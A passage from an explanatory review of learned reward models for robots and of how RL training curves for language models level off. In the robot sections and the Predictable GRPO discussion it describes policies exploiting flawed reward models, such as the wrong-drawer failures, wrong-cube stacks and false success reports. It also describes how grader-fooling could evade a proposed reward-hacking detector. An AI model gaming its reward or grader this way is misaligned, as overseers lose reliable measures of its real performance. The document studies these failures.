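The four methods differ in how they produce the reward, so the results are good evidence that a fixed classifier limited the robot's performance. Ten failures in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%, but a gap between 0% and 100% is too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the policies at 0% would have stayed there, since the runs lasted only a few hours. If the policies had learned to exploit the classifier, more training on the same classifier would not have helped, because the reward would not have discouraged the wrong states.

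In simulation, Singh and colleagues also trained policies on an exact reward that was positive only on success. On a door-opening task, only one of five runs with this reward succeeded, while the classifier with both corrections reached nearly 100% success. As in some of the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the learned reward did better for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simple success classifier can provide a good enough reward for very difficult tasks. For each task, the team behind the system, HIL-SERL, collected data in advance and trained a classifier to give a positive reward for completing the task and zero otherwise. The robot started with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a person could take over the controls to correct it during training.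 After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, success rates were near-perfect on almost all the tasks, which included assembling a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Success rates averaged about twice those of policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data.

The demonstrations and corrections may also have kept the robot near situations the classifier could label correctly, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this. HIL-SERL's success doesn't mean that the same classifier would have been reliable if the policy had explored without human help.

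### Reward models for any task

Training a classifier for every new task is laborious, so more recent work uses general-purpose reward models. These are vision-language models that take a video of a robot and a written instruction and output a score. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to grade a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

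Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so a grader trained on them learns little about failure. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by changing the instruction paired with a video or by cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Without these examples, the smaller model's average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on a test set of 2,831 episodes, each checked by a person.

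Lee and colleagues used three simulated tasks to test whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They saved copies of a reward model at different stages of its training, so that the copies varied in accuracy, and trained policies with each copy using the same algorithm. The copies' accuracy on held-out episodes correlated with the policies' success at 0.83. Because the policies were trained to convergence, this is some of the best evidence in robotics that an inaccurate reward lowers the performance a policy finally reaches. The correlation could still partly reflect differences between the tasks, if tasks that are easier to grade are also easier to learn.

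They also found that a learned pass/fail reward did much worse than a learned progress score, but that an exact pass/fail reward from the simulator did slightly better than both. Pass/fail rewards were therefore detailed enough for these tasks, and the learned version probably did badly because of its errors.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *ROBOMETER*. Their model, Robometer, scores progress at every moment of a video and estimates the probability of success. They also trained simpler versions without the failed attempts or without the comparisons between pairs of videos. They used each version as the reward for closing a drawer and closing a microwave in simulation, with five runs per setting. They chose these tasks because an exact success reward eventually reaches nearly 100% on both. That leaves no room for a higher final success rate, so the comparison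 can only show differences in learning speed. Learning was faster with the full version than with the simpler ones, and took between a quarter and a half as much experience as with the exact reward.

Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) searches for better reward functions in simulation. A language model writes candidate rewards as code, a fixed algorithm trains policies on them, and the results guide the next round. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Because Eureka picks the best candidate using a task score from the simulator, its results apply mainly to guiding a policy when success is already measurable, and less to graders that misjudge success.

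### Comparing reward models on real robots

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward: a person who marked each episode as a success or failure, their larger model, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 episodes, and each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
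| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

With the same starting policy, algorithm and number of steps, the source of the reward made a large difference. On the monkey task, the policy trained on Gemini's rewards had 2 successes and the one trained on human rewards had 15, a gap far too large to be explained by chance in the trials. The gaps between RoboReward and the human are less certain. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives about a 19% chance of a difference at least as large as 10 against 15 if the two policies were equally good, and the difference on the drawer task is only two trials. The runs were also short, so the lower-scoring policies might have caught up with more training.

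Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on another real arm. Both runs steered the same pretrained policy for 10,000 steps, about 40 minutes, and the evaluations again used 20 trials. The first task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The second had two stages, putting a piece of corn in a pot and then putting the lid on.

| Reward | Bowl | Corn and lid |
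|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| RoboReward 4B | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 85% | 70% |

While the robot trained on the bowl task, RoboReward reported success 51 times, and 45 of these reports were false. It often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer reported success 18 times, and all 18 reports were correct. Surprisingly, the policy trained with RoboReward still improved despite so many false reports. The difference between 11 and 17 successes is suggestive but not conclusive, with a p-value of about 0.08 on the same test.

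The two-stage result is stronger (4 successes against 14, p ≈ 0.004), and the reason for the failure is clearer. The original policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often scored this as a success, and the system then moved on to the lid. After training, the robot often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack. A longer run with the same reward would probably have kept reinforcing this mistake. That suggests a ceiling, although 10,000 steps can't establish one.

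In both tasks, the reward model also decided when an episode or stage ended. A false positive therefore rewarded the wrong behaviour and ended the episode or stage before the robot had completed it. The models also differ in that Robometer scores progress continuously, while RoboReward was designed to grade finished episodes. The comparison shows that one reward system worked better than the other, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false positives.

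Liang and colleagues removed some of these complications by training policies on fixed sets of recorded attempts, so the reward could not influence what the robot experienced. On two tasks with a different arm, policies trained with Robometer averaged 2.4 times the success rate of those trained with the best alternative, while RoboReward did about as well as a reward given only at the end of each attempt. They reported the best checkpoint from 30,000 training steps for each reward, so the gap is less likely to come only from faster learning.

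### When success and failure rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from HIL-SERL's, found in *CRITICHACK* that a rising success rate can hide a serious fault in a reward model. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open instead. The simulator recorded both the successes and these wrong-drawer failures independently of the reward.

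Before training, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-drawer error in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 episodes, or 5,040 in total, and the researchers tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
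| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Repaired Robometer | 3 | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training with Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than training on the exact signal, with a 95% interval of about 5.4 to 13.0. Luo and colleagues ran a permutation test, which calculates how often a gap this large would appear if the reward labels were shuffled among the runs. They obtained a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008, which is the smallest possible with five runs per reward because there are only 252 ways to assign the labels. After three more runs for each reward, the gap was 8.3 points and the p-value was 0.0002.

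Slow learning cannot explain this result, because the wrong-drawer rate rose under Robometer and hardly changed under the exact reward. The effect on success is less clear. Success improved by 3.7 points less under Robometer than under the exact reward, and the 95% interval for that difference just reaches zero. In a second study with a different starting policy, the shortfall was 4.9 points and the interval excluded zero. Luo and colleagues stopped every run after 40 rounds, so these figures may not show where performance would have leveled off.

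Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, the figure fell to 54%, close to guessing. Robometer had produced no false reports of success on the bowl task, so reliability on one task does not guarantee reliability on another.

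Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training with a KL penalty. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of each rollout by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures should become more common.

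These averages imply a score of about 0.18 for all other failures. As a rough calculation, suppose every rollout receives the average score for its type, and let 1/β = 2. Success then rises from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures become less common. The measured rates after training were about 27% and 25%. Wrong-drawer failures can increase even when the reward model scores them below successes, if it scores them above rollouts that do nothing useful.

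If a wrong outcome gets the highest scores, stronger optimization can eventually reduce success. This happened in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sources of randomness. In both runs that trained this policy on Robometer's scores with GRPO, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell.

The damage was much greater in a stacking task, where the robot had to put a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, three runs with Robometer raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, so success was at most 31%. With a repaired reward, the same starting policy reached 82% success. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two cubes, success with the original Robometer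 reward rose to 88%.

The repair changes only the images that Robometer receives. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its original place, then renders the images again for scoring. Opening the wrong drawer now earns no reward, because the drawer appears closed in the new images. The failures persisted in a control that rendered the images again without moving anything. On the drawer task, the repaired reward matched the exact signal on both measures. This is close to an ideal test of a reward limit, but the training length was fixed, so the level the drawer policies would eventually reach is unknown.

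The results carried over to a real arm, on which Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials per condition using policies trained in simulation. Policies trained with Robometer had wrong-drawer failures in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the exact signal and 10.8% for the repaired reward. Success rates were similar, between 17.5% and 20.0%, so they alone would have given little reason to prefer one reward over another.

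The formula also suggests a check before training, which is to run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and see whether the reward model gives the wrong-object failures a higher average score than the rollouts they would replace. Luo and colleagues tried this check in nine studies and it was correct in all of them, with seven of the predictions made before training. It takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to know which failures to label, and during training a policy may discover failures that the starting policy never produced.

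## Do the training curves of language models flatten out?

In one of the longest RLVR runs published so far, Khatri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Its pass rate on problems held back from training levelled off at about 65%. Most published runs are far shorter, and over a short range a curve that is about to flatten can look like one that will keep rising. Developers of the largest commercial models have published only fragments of their training curves.

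### The ScaleRL formula

Khatri and colleagues describe training with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the average pass rate after that much compute.
- R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts.
- A, the *asymptote*, is the pass rate the curve approaches as C grows without limit. It is the fitted ceiling.
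- C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- B sets the steepness. Well past C_mid, each doubling of compute divides the remaining gap by about 2^B.

C_mid and B describe how fast the policy learns, and A is the pass rate it approaches. A recipe can learn fast but level off at a low pass rate, or the reverse. Suppose two recipes start from a pass rate of 0.20 and both have B = 1. The fast recipe has A = 0.52 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has A = 0.61 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours.

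| Compute | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 GPU-hours | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 16,000 GPU-hours | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The curves cross at about 5,100 GPU-hours. At 4,000, the quick recipe is still ahead by less than one percentage point, so someone who stopped both runs there would pick the wrong recipe for a long run. The short trials in the ScaleRL study lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, which is why Khatri and colleagues compared fitted curves and not only the latest scores.

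### How the study worked

The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. The main model first learned to imitate worked solutions, then trained on Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. Automatic checkers gave each final answer a reward of +1 or −1. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 steps the policy made 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curves to the scores on these attempts, usually leaving out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises almost linearly. The held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so A is a ceiling for that kind of problem and is weak evidence about maths in general.

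Khatri and colleagues first tested one design choice at a time in short trials. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they ran ScaleRL with larger batches, longer answers, a larger model, and a mixture of maths and code.

For the 16,000-hour runs, they fitted the curve to the first half and predicted the second, and the predictions matched closely. They did the same for the 100,000-hour run, where the first 50,000 hours gave A = 0.645. This second forecast was not very demanding, because the fitted constants imply that the policy had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach about 98% by 100,000, a rise of at most three percentage points. But the run came so close to its fitted ceiling that estimating A required little extrapolation, which makes the value much better supported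 than in the short trials.

The choice of formula matters more when the data stop earlier. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the same run with a power law, the usual formula for pretraining. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.74 when fitted from 5,000 to 50,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. Their search for the best sigmoid only considered ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0, though 0.645 is well inside that range. Three repeats of a single recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and the researchers treat differences below about 0.02 as noise.

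### Which choices moved the ceiling

The table shows fitted values for ScaleRL and several variants. The standard run uses the eight-billion-parameter model, a batch of 768 rollouts and up to 14,000 tokens per answer.

| Run | A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
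| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Like the slow recipe above, the larger batch and the longer answers both have a higher ceiling but need more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it. The larger model has the highest ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Changing the number of attempts per problem while keeping the total batch the same made little difference.

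In the short trials, the loss function also affected A greatly. The loss function determines how strongly each token in a rollout affects the update. In GRPO and DAPO, a token stops contributing once its probability has moved past a set limit. CISPO, a newer loss, caps the token's weight but keeps its contribution, and it reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO's loss. Loosening DAPO's upper limit raised A at first, then lowered it.

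Higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing a mismatch between two programs. One generates the rollouts and the other computes the updates, and rounding differences between them give the same token slightly different probabilities. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so the rounding errors distort it. Computing the final layer at 32-bit precision in both programs removes much of the mismatch.

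Other choices mainly changed the speed of learning. Three ways of normalising advantages gave similar results. PipelineRL is a streaming setup in which the rollout generators start using new weights as soon as they are available. It reached a similar ceiling to the older method with much less compute, largely because fewer chips sat idle. Khatri and colleagues are not fully consistent about data curricula. Their summary lists them among the choices that mostly affect efficiency, but in the short trials, permanently dropping any problem the policy solved at least 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling.

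In runs that each undid one of ScaleRL's choices, every variant ended within about 0.02 of the same ceiling, including the one with lower precision in the final layer and the one with DAPO's loss. So the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 was the effect of precision in an older recipe. With the rest of ScaleRL in place, lower precision made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model, though higher precision still helped the larger model.

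Some of the lower ceilings also come from runs that could not have continued. The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its rollouts were hitting the length limit. Its fitted ceiling, A, is the level it would approach if training stayed stable, but a longer run might have got worse instead of flattening.

Entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are, fell along almost the same path in the runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, even though the larger batch did much better on other tests. Falling entropy therefore doesn't explain why one of these runs levelled off below the other. The popular explanation for plateaus, that outputs become too uniform for the policy to discover anything new, may still be partly right.

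Whether a curve looks flat can also depend on the test. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

### Why a movable ceiling is not yet a reward limit

The maths runs all used the same kind of answer checker, but their fitted ceilings ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. So the policies with low ceilings scored below a level that other policies reached with the same kind of checker.

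The checker could still be limiting performance, though, because a ceiling can depend on both the recipe and the reward. A more accurate checker might have raised the 0.52, the 0.71 or both, but the study didn't vary the checker, so we can't tell. The checker also graded the held-out problems, so A is a ceiling on the graded pass rate, which includes the checker's mistakes.

### Two other ways to fit the curve

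Not every study finds a ceiling. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 maths problems, with three runs per configuration. They measured the test loss L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the policy gets wrong, and fitted

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

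where N is the number of parameters. This means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by the same factor, 10^(−k). If k were 0.05, the factor would be about 0.89, and an error rate of 60% would fall to 53% and then to 48%. The only ceiling in this formula is a perfect score.

The formula had an R² above 0.99, meaning it accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data. Constants estimated from models of up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the results of the 72-billion-parameter model, and the same form also fitted Llama 3 models.

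Tan and colleagues do report a saturation trend, but it concerns a different quantity. The learning efficiency k grows with model size according to

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where N₀ is a fitted constant, so k approaches a maximum of K_max. Beyond 32 billion parameters, making the model larger steepens the curve less and less. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model even beat the 72-billion one, because the same compute paid for more training steps. None of this implies that the score of any one model stops rising.

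Tan and colleagues' result is compatible with ScaleRL's, because they describe the constant efficiency as a feature of the rapid ascent, and a run that ends during the ascent doesn't show the level at which it would have flattened. They also arranged the problems from easy to hard, so the training data changed along with the compute, which could affect the shape of the curve. Repeating problems didn't obviously flatten it. With total training fixed, using a smaller set of problems up to 25 times gave about the same final loss, although 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

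Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, go the other way and build a plateau into the theory. They treat the average reward as a single quantity that settles towards a resting point, like a weight on a spring moving through thick oil. The optimiser's momentum plays the part of the weight's inertia. In the version they fit to data, the reward after t steps is

R(t) = R_∞ − (R_∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

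where R_∞ is the plateau and ω sets the speed. The policy has made 26% of its gain at t = 1/ω and 96% at t = 5/ω. Training for twice as long from there leaves only 0.05% of the gain to come. With the constants of the standard ScaleRL run, doubling the compute at the 96% mark would leave about 1.1%. Two formulas can therefore agree that a run has a ceiling and still disagree about how much is left to gain from a long tail.

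Ghosh and colleagues tested their formula on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K. It fitted the training reward with an R² of at least 0.91, so it can describe these curves, including their slow start. The fit isn't evidence that language models in general reach a plateau, because the derivation assumes that a stable final level exists. GSM8K is also easy enough that a plateau there may partly reflect scores approaching the maximum.

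Raising the group size from 4 to 16 hardly changed the fitted plateau, whereas Nie and colleagues saw small groups fail on the same problem set. The results may differ because group size matters most when the policy rarely succeeds at first, as it did in Nie and colleagues' experiment.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose detecting reward hacking by comparing how far the training reward and the held-out reward have each moved towards their plateaus. They treat a lag in the held-out reward as the warning sign. But both rewards come from checking answers against a key. A lag shows that the policy has learned something that does not carry over to new problems, which may be ordinary overfitting. A policy that fooled the grader equally well on old and new problems would show no lag.

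### When a flattening curve and a straight line fit equally well

The most direct comparison of the two shapes comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 maths problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted each run up to step 200 with the ScaleRL sigmoid and with a log-linear formula:

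R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

Here b is the gain per unit of log compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. The predictions were then checked by continuing both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Up to step 200, the sigmoid and the straight line often fit almost equally well. For the maths-only run on the 2024 AIME, for example, the sigmoid had an R² of 0.981 and the straight line 0.982. After that the two curves diverged. The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, but the run with added code began to flatten, and the sigmoid gave better predictions on MATH-500, the AIME, a planning test called ACPBench and the average of the benchmarks. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable than those for maths.

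The close match in the middle of training follows from the shape of the sigmoid. If q is the share of the total gain made so far, the slope of the curve against the natural logarithm of compute is

(A − R₀) × B × q(1 − q)

The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is 50% and 0.21 when q is 30% or 70%. The slope therefore changes by only 16% across that range, which covers more than a fivefold increase in compute when B = 1. A bend this slight isn't visible in noisy benchmark scores. By q = 90%, the slope has dropped to 36% of its maximum, and the bend is much easier to see.

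A straight line can't continue forever, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Cheng and colleagues' log-linear fit for the run with code implies a gain of about 6.6 percentage points on the 2024 AIME per doubling of compute. At that rate, the pass rate would rise from the 46% measured at step 200 to 100% after about eight more doublings. It remains unclear whether the curve bends near 100% or well below it.

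Fits to short runs answer that question poorly. Cheng and colleagues repeated the sigmoid fits, measuring compute in training steps instead of GPU-hours. The table shows the resulting ceilings. Both columns use the same scores. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Run and test | A, using GPU-hours | A, using steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only, MATH-500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Maths only, 2024 AIME | 0.361 | 0.379 |
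| Maths only, ACPBench | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| Maths and code, 2024 AIME | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Maths and code, LiveCodeBench | 0.485 | 0.380 |

The two values of 1.000 are just the largest the fit allowed. On LiveCodeBench, the run with code rose from 29.4% to 36.7% by step 200, which is about 85% of its possible gain if the ceiling is 0.380 and about 38% if it is 0.485. Cheng and colleagues caution against treating such values as long-run ceilings.

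They also report how many problems each model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts, a measure called pass@1024. The untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, although it got only about 16% right on a single attempt. After maths training, single-attempt accuracy was about 33%, and the number of problems solved at least once fell to 25. A fitted ceiling near 0.36 on this test therefore doesn't mean that the model was unable to produce right answers to the other problems. But some of those rare successes may be luck, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a model could guess the right one in 1,024 attempts.

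### What is known about frontier models

For the largest models, the public record consists mostly of rough compute totals. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was 3.75% of the pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

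These figures show that developers expected more reinforcement learning to improve their models, but they don't include the training curves. They also explain why spending could grow so quickly at first. When reinforcement learning uses 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can scale it up tenfold and raise the combined total by only about a third. After a 27-fold increase, it uses as much compute as pretraining, and another tenfold increase multiplies total compute by more than five. Progress could then slow because of cost even if the curve kept its slope.

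Meta published a little more in 2026 about its model Muse Spark. Cheng and colleagues report that scores on the training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps. This is evidence against a plateau within the range shown, but it can't rule one out beyond that range, because the two fits on Qwen3 looked alike until step 200.

*How Well Does RL Scale?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the slopes of two charts OpenAI published for o1. One plotted AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the compute used to answer each question. Both compute axes were logarithmic, and accuracy rose roughly in a straight line on each chart. Ord read the slope for training as about half the slope for answering. On that reading, a gain that takes 10 times as much compute per question takes about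 100 times as much training compute. He concluded that reinforcement learning scales poorly, and that much of its benefit comes from enabling models to use longer reasoning.

Ord argues that a training curve that is straight on a logarithmic axis has no ceiling, but each equal gain costs many times more than the last, so at some point nobody will pay for the next one. To outsiders, a developer who stops for that reason looks much like one whose curve has flattened.

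The charts are weak evidence on their own, though, because they cover only one model and one exam, and the ScaleRL experiments show that changing the recipe can alter both the speed of learning and the final level. The gains from training and from longer reasoning are also not fully separate. If a model can make use of a longer answer only after reinforcement learning, both contribute to the gain. When Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit during training from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645.

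### Why rising benchmark scores don't settle it

Leading models kept setting higher benchmark scores through 2026, but this does not establish that reinforcement learning has not flattened, because a new release usually differs from the last in many ways at once. The developer may have changed the pretraining, the supply of training tasks, the reinforcement-learning recipe, the amount of reasoning allowed per question and the tools available during the test. Any of these can raise the score even if each model's reinforcement-learning curve levels off as before.

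In the ScaleRL runs, the standard model had a ceiling of 0.61, the version with longer answers 0.645, and the larger model 0.71. If a company released these three models in that order, a chart of its releases would show steady progress, even if the company had trained each one until it stopped improving.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 150 studies and system reports. It treats a higher ceiling, more efficient training and a change in how the model was measured as separate possible explanations for a higher score. Telling them apart requires knowing how much unique data the developer used, how often it was repeated, how much compute was used for training, how much was allowed for each answer, whether the grader changed and exactly how the model was tested.

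The most informative evidence about a single frontier model would be a series of checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run, all tested with the same tools and the same limit on reasoning. The run would have to continue well past the midpoint of the sigmoid, or the sigmoid and the straight line would again fit equally well.

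## What has raised a flattened curve?

Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by changing the training recipe, answer length or model size while using the same kind of answer checker. Other researchers have pushed language models past a plateau with more pretraining, partial credit, new kinds of task or more attempts at each problem. If one of these factors changes at the same time as the grader, its effect is easy to mistake for that of better grading.

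### More pretraining

Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model learns to predict text, and this pretraining largely determines what the policy is able to try. Measuring its influence means pretraining many models from scratch, which is too expensive at normal scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess as a cheaper substitute. Their models have between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, and they read and write only chess moves. Training has three stages:

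1. The model learns to predict the next move in games that people played on Lichess, a chess website.
2. It imitates worked solutions to puzzles. Each one lists several ways the game could continue, also written as moves, and then commits to one of them.
3. It practises on puzzles with GRPO. An attempt earns 1 if every move the model plays matches the solution, and 0 otherwise.

Each step of a puzzle has a single best move, so the grading should contain very few errors and is unlikely to cause a plateau.

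Shen and colleagues fitted the ScaleRL sigmoid to ten runs of 20-million-parameter models that had received different amounts of pretraining. The fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, measured as the share of test puzzles solved in one attempt. More pretraining therefore nearly quadrupled the ceiling, with the same network size and reward.

Runs with a lower pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the moves in games it hasn't seen, also tended to have higher ceilings. A straight line through the ten points accounts for 90% of the variation in the ceilings. The rank correlation is weaker, at −0.73, because some runs had both a lower loss and a lower ceiling than their neighbours. The linear fit may therefore depend heavily on the runs at the extremes.

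Nobody knows yet whether the same relation holds for the ceilings of larger models. Those models were still improving when training ended, and Shen and colleagues estimate that determining a ceiling would have taken about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for each run.

They could still compare the rising parts of the curves, using 36 runs with models of four sizes. At any given amount of reinforcement-learning compute, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened as training went on, from −0.93 at 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations to −0.99 at 10²⁰. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in compute. So reinforcement learning did not make up for weak pretraining within this range, and if anything the gap grew. A one-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on between 10 and 200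 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed a similar pattern.

More pretraining isn't always the better use of extra compute. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute to put into reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. The formula behind these comparisons is less reliable outside the model sizes used to fit it. When Shen and colleagues left out the largest of the four sizes and predicted its scores from the other three, the typical error was 0.048, about three times the error for the other sizes.

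### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If pretraining matters this much, reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities the model already has. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RLVR outperform their base models when k is small, but the base models catch up as k grows, and some overtake them. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

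A made-up two-problem test shows how the curves can cross. The first two columns give the chance of solving each problem in one attempt.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to anyone who asks once, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. Pass@1 alone would show only the improvement.

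A high pass@k is imperfect evidence of ability. Some successes at large k are lucky guesses, for example on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers. Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, a model that cannot solve a problem will appear to solve it in 92% of tests with 256 attempts. Conversely, 256 failures don't prove that the probability of success is zero.

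A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability their models gave each one before and after reinforcement learning. On easy test puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, more often than on easy ones, training lifted correct moves into the top three from a probability below 5%, or strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. Wrong moves never earned a reward, so their increase was probably a side effect of what the model learned on other puzzles.

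Shen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning simply sharpens the model's preferences. If it did, raising every move's old probability to the same power and rescaling would reproduce the new probabilities. The fit was only moderate, and the best-fitting power varied a lot between positions.

This rules out the crudest version of the sharpening view, but it contradicts Yue and colleagues less directly than it may seem. A move with a 4% probability would come up at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time, so by pass@k with a large enough k, the model could already find it. The pass@k results are also mixed. In the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly during reinforcement learning, and more pretraining often raised it more than reinforcement learning did. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) saw pass@k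 hold steady or rise while they trained a reasoning model at the company Zyphra, except where it was already at its maximum.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most training runs are too short. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) tests much longer training on a wider range of tasks. A later model from this line of work, ProRL-1.5B-v2, trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in maths, coding, logic, science and instruction following. Long runs can show that an earlier plateau was temporary. Showing that a model has gained a new ability also requires comparing it with a base model given very many attempts, and even then the result depends on the number of attempts. Even with longer training, ProRL-1.5B-v2 eventually stopped improving.

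### Partial credit

Another explanation for the flattening is that pass/fail rewards carry too little information about answers that may be thousands of tokens long. If a policy succeeds half the time, each reward carries one bit, which is the maximum. At a success rate of 5% or 95%, a reward carries about 0.29 bits on average, and at 1% or 99% it carries about 0.08.

A *dense* reward also gives credit for progress towards a solution. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared the two kinds of reward on one problem from the 2025 AIME. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

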